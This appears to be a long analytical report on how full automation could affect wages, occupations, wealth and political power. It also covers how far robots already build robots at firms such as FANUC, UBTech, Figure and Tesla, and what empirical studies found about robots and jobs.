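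Better technology could offset this. Barnett thinks it might do so for many years but doubts that it could do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A shortage of other capital could lower wages sooner. If robots and AI multiplied the supply of labour tenfold before anyone could expand the railways and factories, and labour's exponent in the equation were 0.6, wages would fall by 60%. Barnett guesses, without deriving it from the equation, that the chance of wages below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

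Fixed resources also worsen the outlook for wages in Korinek and Suh's model. If these resources receive 10% of income, investment eventually falls behind even automation at its traditional pace. Wages peak after about ten years, and human labour is no longer scarce after 25 years.

These economists differ in whether they assume that everything people need for their work, apart from their own labour, can expand without becoming more expensive. Caselli and Manning's result roughly requires this assumption. Restrepo leaves out most of the things that could run short. In Korinek and Suh's model, equipment becomes expensive because it can earn so much without workers, and in Barnett's argument land can't expand at all. A fast robot production loop would make capital expensive from the start and land expensive later, which favours the pessimists on wages unless technology improves very quickly.

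### Office work first, then manual work

Models that treat workers as interchangeable give little indication of which professions would lose their value first. Forethought expects office work to be first, during the stage when AI directs human manual workers. Its estimate of a tenfold rise in output at that stage is the rounded product of 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs. The figure for workers is based on evidence that the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The figure for firms assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the top ones. This is probably the weakest of the three, because top firms may owe some of their lead to newer machines, better locations or the best recruits, which AI advice could not give to every firm. Doubling the manual workforce would also require tools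 and materials for twice as many people. If each of the three gains were half as large, the factors would be 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and output would still rise 4.5-fold.

Even if manual work were plentiful, it might not pay well, because lawyers who could no longer find legal work would compete for it with existing builders and warehouse staff. In Korinek and Suh's model, this kind of competition makes wages collapse temporarily during a burst of automation, and they suggest AI's rapid takeover of cognitive jobs as an example of such a burst. People with scarce manual skills would probably do better than the model implies. An electrician, for example, could earn more while former lawyers were still learning the trade.

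Physical work might hold its value for some time. In Bara's example, the labour share of income falls from 100% to 50% once machines can do the cognitive task, and stays there for decades until they can also do the physical one.

Binder expects an early boom in factory jobs, which would come from firms restarting idle plants and running underused ones harder. The boom might end before a young worker could finish an apprenticeship. If each robot replaced four full-time workers, ten million robots could do the work of 40 million people, and Binder's model reaches that scale of production within a few years.

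Restrepo describes two ways a profession could lose its value. If computing is plentiful and only the right method is missing, a discovery can make a skill no longer scarce at once, and pay drops suddenly when the last task within that skill is automated. If the method exists but machines are scarce, people move gradually to their remaining tasks and pay changes smoothly. Office work seems closer to the first case, because a company can copy software quickly, and manual work closer to the second, because somebody has to build the robots.

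In the first case, people whose tasks cannot yet be automated might earn a large temporary premium. Korinek and Suh likewise find that if workers differ in skill, pay can rise sharply for a shrinking group at the top while everyone else's falls to the cost of using a machine instead. The workers who had invested most in their skills would lose the most once machines could do their work.

### Which occupations the loop must replace

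A robot production loop needs only the occupations that help make robots, factories, materials and power. Binder's automated workforce consists mainly of machines for construction, machining and assembly. Closing the loop also requires mining and transport, as in Altman's version.

| Work | Does the loop need it? | What would mainly limit or support pay |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, planning, accounts | Yes | The cost of computing |
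| Construction, machining, assembly, mining, transport | Yes | The cost of robots, once there are enough of them |
| Cooking, cleaning and driving for households | No | The cost of robots, which could do this work too |
| Care, teaching, live performance | No | How much customers will pay for a human |
| Judges, priests, lawmakers | No | Laws and customs that reserve the role for people |

Occupations outside the loop could still be at risk. A robot that can assemble machinery could probably also clean a kitchen, and people who lost factory jobs would look for work in the remaining occupations.

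Restrepo makes a similar distinction between bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. He suggests energy, food, logistics and infrastructure as bottlenecks, and the arts, hospitality, design and judicial work as possible supplementary work. He expects machines to take over every bottleneck, while people might keep some supplementary work forever. He doesn't expect that work to pay well, because machines would replace people if their pay rose above the cost of replacing them. In his model, people keep these jobs because enough of them are available to do the work cheaply.

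That conclusion would change if customers valued having a person do the work. The economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss this "relational sector" in the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026). Suppose total income grew a hundredfold and people spent 5% of it on services from other people. If labour earns about 60% of income today, its share would fall to 5%, but total pay would be about eight times as high. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence that workers are getting poorer.

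Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans would hold in every field. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. The answer is less clear for priests and football players, because people value them partly for being human.

Governments could also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic", and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even when full automation was technically possible. In one simulation, a planner who wants the fastest wage growth begins to hold back automation in year 14. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually almost all the output the economy could have had is lost. The restrictions might also be hard to maintain. People might object to human judges if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, and advanced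 robots might pass for human.

### Who would own the robots

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be much better off after full automation, even if wages collapse, because people also earn money from investments. All three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the question. Living standards can rise while wages fall, but whether most people benefit depends on who owns the investments.

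Ownership in the United States today is very unequal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. They also give Gini coefficients, which range from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for public shares. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

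If all income came from capital and every kind of wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth, with a coefficient of about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect income to be more unequal than that, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house in Kansas City would contribute nothing to making robots. Shares in robot makers would gain the most, especially shares in private start-ups, which most people cannot buy.

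The gap could then widen. Today, when rich people save more, they add to the stock of machines, which raises wages and lowers the return on capital. Both effects counteract inequality, and full automation would remove them. Suppose two families start with the same wealth and earn 40% a year on it, but one reinvests everything and the other spends half its income. After ten years, the first would have almost five times as much as the second. Trammell and Patel add that large investors usually earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private firms. Such firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

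They also predict that poorer countries would stop catching up with richer ones. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by giving their workers better machines and methods. If production no longer needed workers, each country's relative income would depend mainly on how much capital it started with, unless it had valuable natural resources.

Trammell and Patel conclude that without a global, highly progressive tax on capital, inequality would become extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that the argument combines several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying taxes. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated and sometimes absurd assumptions. Trammell and Patel's conclusion, for example, assumes that courts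 would keep enforcing people's ownership of machines that did all the work, including defending the state.

Supporting people would take only a modest tax if output grew as Binder expects. If output were ten times today's, 6% of it would equal everything workers earn now. Governments could give half of all output to the public without ending the rapid growth. Collecting the money would be difficult. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek points out that the whole tax system is based on the assumption that people earn money by working. Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes, which is why Trammell and Patel want a global tax.

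Economists have proposed other remedies. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a basic income funded by taxation. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns.

### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

Workers' savings also help pay for machines, so early automation could undermine itself. The economist Jeffrey Sachs and his co-authors describe a "paradox of robotic productivity", in which better robots lower the wages of the workers they compete with and can reduce total output a generation later. This effect is most likely when people care little about the future and robots are close substitutes for workers.

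Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when this dependence would end. They define breakaway as the point at which savings from machine and other capital income can pay for all the investment that further automation needs. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and must invest 25 to continue automating. Machines and other capital earn 40, and their owners save half, which provides 20. Workers earn 60 and save a tenth, which provides 6. This economy has not reached breakaway, because it needs the workers' savings to cover the 25.

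If further automation then raises the income of capital and machines to 60, their owners save 30 and no longer need the workers' money, even if the investment requirement has risen to 28. Breakaway can happen even if output has fallen slightly, because income has moved to people who save more of it. Being able to pay for robots indefinitely is different from closing the robot production loop, which requires robots that can build themselves, and either could happen first.

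In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job remains human as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a person. They show that automation can shrink total labour income by eliminating jobs while pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. A government that tracked only the average wage of people in work could miss most of this loss.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Breakaway would remove one source of workers' economic leverage, and robots that could replace workers would remove another, the threat to stop working. Binder worries about the political effects. He thinks governments have stayed accountable partly because they need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. He warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", with rulers able to ignore their people, as rulers who live off oil revenue often do.

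Oil states show that this outcome is possible but not inevitable. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and its government still answers to voters. Several Gulf monarchies support their citizens generously but give them little political power. Oil-rich rulers still need people to staff the army and police, and those people can refuse orders, whereas a ruler with robot soldiers might not depend on anyone's cooperation.

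Competition between countries could make governments more tempted to neglect their people. In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI. A government that gave its people little could reinvest more and grow faster than its rivals. But a government that invests badly could fall behind, and a ruler whom nobody can criticise may be slow to notice the mistake.

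Citizens would have the most leverage while the economy still needed their work, including during the manual-work boom that Forethought expects. If they secured votes, legal rights and a share of the robots during that period, later governments would have to take them away openly. Once robots did all the work, citizens would have much less to offer in return for a share of the income.

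## How much of the loop exists in today's factories

Robot makers still depend on human workers in late 2026, though a few of their factories need hardly anyone on the floor. The best-known of these belong to FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, machine tools and the electronics that control them. More than forty years ago, *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) described a new FANUC factory where a large number of robots assembled motors.

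### FANUC's robots that build robots

Shinichi Tanzawa, FANUC's European president, called the company's production "almost completely automated" in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021). He said FANUC had more than 4,000 robots in its own factories, one of which used robots to assemble new robots. Most of the people there were engineers, who received an alarm on their phones when something went wrong.

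Tanzawa was selling automation, and FANUC's descriptions of its individual factories are more modest. According to the company's *Introduction of Factories*, robots cast, bend and trim metal parts, paint them, and load the lathes. Robots also handle every step in making servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive a robot's motors, from fitting the circuit boards to final testing. For the robot factory, FANUC mentions automatic transport and testing but not automatic assembly. People work with robots to assemble the spindles of FANUC's machine tools and the heavy parts of its moulding machines.

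FANUC also builds some of its own production machines. Its moulding machines produce plastic parts for its motors, and its machine tools cut parts for more machine tools. In a machining factory that opened in 2024, FANUC also automated set-up jobs, such as changing the jaws that grip a workpiece. Machining can continue unattended through nights and weekends. The trade site Industrial Automation India puts the limit for unattended operation at 30 days and adds that people are still essential for maintenance, programming and supervision. FANUC lists no mine, steelworks or chip plant among its factories.

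When FANUC built its 750,000th robot, it was making about 8,000 a month, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. If it had about 4,000 robots in its factories at the time, they helped make another 4,000 every two weeks, along with machine tools and other products, so it could have doubled its robot workforce in two weeks by keeping the new ones. It sold them instead, presumably because more robots would have added little output without more castings, chips or customers. A shortage of robots therefore does not limit robot production at FANUC, the most automated robot maker.

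### Humanoid factories and their claims

UBTech, a Chinese company, started production at a humanoid robot factory in Liuzhou on September 12th, 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) presents the factory as a case of robots making robots. Two of UBTech's humanoid models unstack, load and carry materials alongside human operators, and the line also has robot arms, driverless vehicles and rotating workbenches. All the jobs Gasgoo attributes to the humanoids involve moving things. The article does not say who or what fastens the joints and connects the wiring, and it gives no figure for how much of the line is automated.

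Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) repeats the figures of 10,000 robots a year and one every ten minutes. Making 10,000 robots at that pace would take about 1,670 hours, a little less than one eight-hour shift every working day of the year. Running day and night, the line could make more than 52,000 a year. So either the plant plans to run a single shift, or ten minutes is its best pace rather than its average. A single shift would make sense if the line needs its human staff, or if UBTech can't sell more robots. The company sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 for 590 million yuan, or about $96,000 each.

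PrimeBOT, another Chinese company, raised its daily assembly capacity from 10 humanoids to 240 in 37 days, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). Capacity doubled about every eight days, but the company did this by filling an assembly line with parts and equipment from elsewhere, and Xinhua does not attribute the increase to robots doing the assembly. PrimeBOT also finished its 10,000th robot two weeks after its 5,000th. This averages about 360 a day, more than the stated capacity, so the two figures probably cover different dates or different lines. At a steady 360 a day, the total would grow linearly and take four weeks to double again.

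*Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives more detail about who does what at a plant in Foshan that can also make 10,000 humanoids a year. Driverless vehicles deliver the parts, and technicians with automated equipment assemble arms, legs, torsos and heads at separate stations. The work includes wiring, calibrating sensors and dozens of other procedures. At the end, a technician gives each robot a firm push to check its balance. Further up the supply chain, engineers in Hebei ran more than 600 tests to develop a steel 0.2 millimetres thick for the motors, and a garment worker in Shanghai sews the robots' protective covers.

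Figure, an American start-up, promised in March 2025 that its humanoids would help build other humanoids that same year. *BotQ*, Figure's announcement of its factory, describes plans for them to assemble components and carry material between stations. The automation it describes in detail consists of ordinary machines, such as one that greases gearboxes and another that tests battery cells. Figure assembles its own actuators (the motorised joints), hands and batteries but buys many of the individual parts.

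In its 2026 production update, Figure reported that it had gone from building one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and had delivered more than 350. It attributes the increase to better parts from hundreds of suppliers and new software across 150 workstations. Figure says the finished robots are used for research, data collection, housework and commercial trials, and does not mention any of them building robots. Just over 80% of the robots pass the final tests at the first attempt. Someone has to find the faults in the rest, and that work is harder to automate than greasing a gearbox.

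Figure has also shown that manufacturing can get much cheaper without humanoid labour. It redesigned its robot so that parts that once took over a week on a cutting machine now take under 20 seconds in a steel mould. This kind of learning could speed up a robot production loop, but here human engineers did it.

### Tesla's Optimus

Musk has made the largest claims about robots that reproduce, and Tesla has the largest plans. On October 21, 2026, he told investors that Tesla had begun "early production" of Optimus at Fremont, California, on a line meant to make a million a year. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk expected to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. Tesla's written update for the quarter set no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). In December, Musk estimated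 that large-scale production would come around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the best account of what the robots do, which comes from the news site The Information. Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. At 500 a week, the line would run at 2.6% of its planned capacity. Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. The ones in its factories do specific programmed tasks in human-supervised areas.

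Tesla moved workers and engineers from its car lines to staff the Optimus line. The robots' hands are fragile, parts arrive misaligned, and suppliers struggle to maintain quality at higher volumes. This is common for a new product, but it means that in late 2026 Optimus adds to the demand for human factory work and contributes to making more robots mainly by providing data.

### What robots can do on a factory floor

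Fixed robots are fast and reliable at jobs that engineers have arranged for them, with each part arriving in a known position. Humanoids are supposed to take over jobs that nobody has rearranged for robots. The most detailed record of a humanoid doing this comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Figure 02 robot put sheet-metal parts on a fixture for ordinary industrial robots to weld.

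The first public claims about this project were exaggerated. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations", but a BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that a single robot worked at the plant at any one time, moving parts outside production hours. The robot later joined the working line, and BMW Group says it supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months.

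Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time. At three parts per cycle, that is about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds, while the job required one every 84 seconds. The average may include waiting and early trials, so it doesn't prove that the robot was too slow, but it provides no evidence that the robot kept the required pace all day.

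Figure published targets for its robot to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift, but it didn't say whether the robot met them. A ten-hour shift at 84 seconds a cycle has about 430 cycles, so even a robot that met the 99% target could get four wrong every shift. The forearm broke down more often than any other part, which fits Tesla's trouble with hands.

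In 2026, Figure's newer robot began work at the same plant on sequencing, a logistics task that Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes as a first demonstration. The other evidence from 2026 is mostly qualitative. People are still faster than humanoids in factories, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics sees no strong business case for humanoids yet, particularly in industry. It finds that most humanoid applications are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. Remote operation may keep the operator out of danger, but it saves little labour.

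Companies publish how many robots they have built much more readily than how many hours a robot works before someone has to help it. The second figure matters more for the loop, because a robot that needs help every hour replaces very little human labor.

### How fast output is growing

Epoch AI, a research group, has made the most careful estimate of how quickly factories could build robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts with output in 2025 and the trend since 2022. The last column of the table converts the paper's doubling times into annual growth.

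| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |

Denain and Rivière warn against expecting humanoid output to keep doubling every six months, which would bring it to about 75 million robots in 2031. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so their purchases are weak evidence of demand for robots that do useful work. Investors have also been paying for growth before any proof that the robots are useful. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* puts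 investment in humanoids at about $3 billion in 2025, roughly double the year before.

UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 3.7 times as many as a year earlier, which fits a doubling time of about six months. Denain and Rivière estimate that the whole world made about 16,000 in all of 2025. But only 921 of the humanoids UBTech sold were full-size, up from 45, and smaller models are unlikely to replace many factory workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sales of humanoids taller than 140 centimetres in 2025. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 16,000, because the federation's figure comes from a sample of suppliers and covers robots meant for commercial work.

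Industrial robots, which do most of the robot work in factories today, are growing in number far more slowly. Companies installed just over 600,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and the number in use grew by 9% to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At 9% a year, the number in use takes eight years to double. It grew by only about 400,000 in 2025, so around a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

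China installed 354,000 of these robots, 59% of the total and almost 60,000 more than the year before. That increase accounts for practically all of the world's growth. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations worldwide in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year from 2026. If robots were already reinforcing their own production on a large scale, it should be visible in these figures, but the federation expects growth to slow.

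### Wartime speeds

Demand for a robot that could do most manual jobs would be far higher than demand for today's robots. To estimate the effect on output, Denain and Rivière looked at sudden increases in demand for other complicated goods. The table gives the factor by which annual output grew before and after each increase, and the ratio between the two.

| Product | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Ratio |
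|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

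Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the usual range for how much a shock multiplies the annual growth factor. Quadruped output grows 2.3-fold a year, so a shock at the top of the range would raise that to about 5-fold, a doubling every five months. For robotic arms, vacuum cleaners and drones, they estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months. Even 16 months looks optimistic for arms, whose output grows by only 9% a year. Multiplying that growth factor of 1.09 by 1.4 gives a doubling time of nearly 20 months.

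Wartime production is an imperfect guide to how fast robot production could grow. A government at war can order a car company to make tanks, but a robot company can't order other companies to make robots. On the other hand, the market for a machine that replaces manual workers could be much larger than the market for tanks. Even with unlimited government money, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing.

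### Factories, gears and the outlook for 2030

The first delay is building new factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that a company with plenty of money could build one in six to nine months in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual, and in two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant would take six to ten months. Tesla converted a car line in Fremont and began building a dedicated Optimus factory in Texas in late March 2026. Zhou reports in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (2026) that most of the Texas factory's steel frame was up by September.

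Tesla plans to eventually make 10 million robots a year at its Texas site. Based on the floor space that car and robot factories need today, Denain and Rivière calculate that this would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's entire existing Texas plant. One new building will not be enough unless Tesla can make far more robots per square foot than carmakers make cars.

Parts are the other limit, though many are already plentiful. Makers of cameras, batteries, bearings, wiring and ordinary motor steel produce so much that demand from robots would add little. A Chinese steelmaker told People's Daily Online that a humanoid uses about 10 kilograms of electrical steel. At that rate, 10 million humanoids would use 0.5% of China's output.

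The scarcest parts are precision reducers, sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. In Denain and Rivière's reference design, six are planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints, and four are cycloidal reducers, common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went to humanoids. The limit would be 1.25 million for torque sensors and about 4.5 million for servo motors.

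If Optimus needed as many reducers as the reference design, Tesla's Fremont line at full capacity would use twice the world's current supply. Dexterous hands make the shortage worse. The current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and robots with similar hands could triple the industry's demand for reducers. Some jobs, such as warehouse work, can be done with simple grippers.

Reducers need not stay scarce. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of chip-making, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect supply to quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one. The next table gives their estimates of annual production rates at the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027.

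| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime comparison alone would have allowed 10 to 30 million humanoids. The lower figures account for the year or so that companies would spend mostly building capacity. They also assume that people run all of the production, because Denain and Rivière largely set aside the possibility of robots building robots, which they expect to speed up output only after the first few waves. The estimates are therefore most useful for judging how many robots could exist when a loop begins. Binder's figure of tens of millions within a few years describes what could happen after that.

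### The human work behind each robot

Final assembly accounts for a small part of the labour in a robot, though it gets most of the attention. Denain and Rivière expect factories to need 40,000 to 120,000 workers to make 10 million humanoids a year, which is 8 to 24 hours per robot if each worker works 2,000 hours a year. Today's plants need more time per robot. RoboFab, the factory of the American company Agility Robotics, plans for 500 staff, and Denain and Rivière think 6,000 robots a year is realistic there, which would mean about 170 hours per robot.

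Forethought puts the cost of a humanoid today at $100,000 and guesses that labour is about half the cost of making equipment. At $30 an hour, $50,000 of labour is roughly 1,700 hours of work across the supply chain. Assembly at RoboFab's rate would be a tenth of that. On the same assumptions, a $30,000 robot from a large, efficient factory would take 500 hours, 2–5% of them for assembly. Many suppliers pay much less than $30 an hour, so the true total is probably higher and assembly's share lower.

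If robots did all the final assembly, the same human workforce could make at most about 11% more robots by the closure formula, since 1/(1 − 0.1) = 1.11. The humanoids at Liuzhou do only some of the carrying and loading, so their effect must be smaller. FANUC has automated more of the chain, including castings and motor parts, but it also relies on other companies for metal and chips. Robots help to make robots in many factories, but the loop is very far from closed, and almost all the remaining human work happens where visitors to a robot factory don't see it.

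A fall in human hours per robot, counted across suppliers as well as the final plant, would show that robots are doing more of the work of building robots. Rising sales would not, because people can build more robots too. Few companies publish figures on hours, but other evidence could stand in for them. If the Liuzhou line began turning out 50,000 robots a year with its current staff, its robots would have taken over more than the carrying. A repeat order after a trial would be better evidence than the trial itself. State of AI also suggests watching how often people have to intervene and how much maintenance the robots need.

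Repairs matter especially, because a growing stock of robots that only people can fix needs a growing number of people. Building and equipping factories matters too, and there robots would have to cope with a site that changes every day. If reducer makers began opening plants faster and with smaller crews because robots did the installation, the loop would have reached the part of the supply chain that currently limits humanoid production most.

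## What robots and AI have done to jobs so far

Robots still need people's help to build other robots, but they have been replacing workers at particular factory tasks for decades. Economists have measured what happened to jobs and pay. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the evidence is still mostly about conventional robots in factories and warehouses, not general-purpose humanoids.

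### Comparing places with more and fewer robots

The best-known study divides the United States into commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, followed these zones from 1990 to 2007. They had no count of the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure from its mix of industries:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry).

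If carmakers added 100 robots per thousand workers and other industries added none, a town where a fifth of the workers made cars would have an exposure of 20 robots per thousand workers.

American firms might have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs directly, such as a local labour dispute or a change in demand. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in European countries that were ahead in robotics. They also checked that the exposed zones were not already on a different path between 1970 and 1990.

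One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with an area without robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Some of those jobs were in shops and construction, because people who had lost factory work spent less locally.

The national effect is smaller than the local one because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people employed nationally by 0.2 percentage points, or two jobs per thousand people, and wages by 0.42%. If about 600 of every 1,000 people work, one robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand people, so each robot eliminates about 3.3 jobs. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007.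 With roughly 200 million people of working age, the total loss would be about 400,000 jobs, which is small for the country but serious for some car-making towns.

Other machinery and computer equipment did not have the same negative effect. This fits the idea that robots take over workers' tasks, while many other machines make workers more productive.

The same method gives a different result in Germany, which uses far more robots. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) studied 402 regions from 1994 to 2014. Each additional robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but employment outside manufacturing grew by about two jobs. Most of the new jobs were in services for other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security.

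The average region gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers over twenty years and, by these estimates, lost about 2% of its manufacturing jobs as a result. Manufacturing employment fell by about 17% in that time, so most of the decline had other causes. The estimates are also imprecise, and neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is clearly different from zero by the more cautious of the two error margins that Dauth and colleagues report.

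Institutions such as unions may explain part of the difference from the United States, because the German losses were concentrated in regions where unions were weak. Exports may also matter, because the gains in services came mainly from robots in car-making, and Germany sells many of its cars abroad. If cheaper production helped German carmakers win customers from foreign ones, some of the lost jobs would have been in other countries and would not appear in a study of German regions.

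Few people already working in German factories lost their jobs to robots. These workers became more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a new and better-paid role. The harm fell mainly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started their careers in services instead. More of them also went to university rather than into vocational training, so they may not have ended up worse off. Workers who did have to leave their plant usually earned less afterwards and did not easily recover.

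Chinese factories added most of their robots after 2010. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016. The paper combines survey interviews with the same people, held every two years from 2010 to 2016, with estimates of robot exposure in their cities.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots, roughly the gap between a typical city and a clearly more robotised one, reduced a person's chance of having a job by 5 percentage points, or about 7%. Higher unemployment accounted for four of those points, and people leaving the labour force accounted for the fifth. Among people who kept working, hourly pay fell by 8% and hours rose by 8%, leaving annual income about the same. Older workers retired earlier, while younger ones took more technical training.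 The losses were largest among men and people with little education.

**Across countries.** *Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, compares industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. It estimates that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which compounds to about 5% over the period. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it shrank. An earlier version of the paper also found that wages rose. Graetz and Michaels summarised that version for a general audience in *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*.

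These results may reflect differences between industries more than the effect of robots. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) show in *Robots at Work?* that the results hold only when the comparison includes industries that hardly use robots. The effects largely disappear among industries that use many. Industries that hardly use robots, such as education, differ from heavy users, such as carmaking, in many other ways.

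*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) pooled 644 estimates from 33 studies of how robots affect employment. The average effect was minimal, though results were worse for the United States and for manufacturing. An average near zero is compatible with both the American losses and the German shift from factories to services, so it is little help in predicting what would happen to any particular worker.

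### Why firms with robots hire more people

Studies of individual firms usually find higher employment at firms that adopt robots. In France, only 598 of 55,390 manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms employed a fifth of all manufacturing workers. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that employment at these firms grew by 10.9% more than at similar firms. Their value added grew by 20% more, while workers' share of it fell by 4.3 percentage points.

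Some of these firms would probably have grown anyway, since successful firms are more likely to invest in robots. Others grew by taking customers from competitors. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose by 10 percentage points, their competitors' employment fell by 2.5%.

In a hypothetical French industry with 1,000 workers, 200 work at firms that buy robots. Employment grew by a smaller percentage at large robot users than at small ones, so weighting firms by size gives an average gain of about 3.5%, or 7 jobs. Competition from robot users removes 39 jobs across the industry, for a net loss of 32 jobs, or 3.2%. This calculation leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

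A similar pattern appears in Spain, where firms without robots lost 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rose from zero to half, according to VoxEU's *Robots and firms*. *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that firms that imported robots between 2001 and 2012 increased employment, average wages and market share. Giuntella and colleagues found losses among Chinese workers, but they studied a later period, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Both could be right if firms with robots took business from firms without them.

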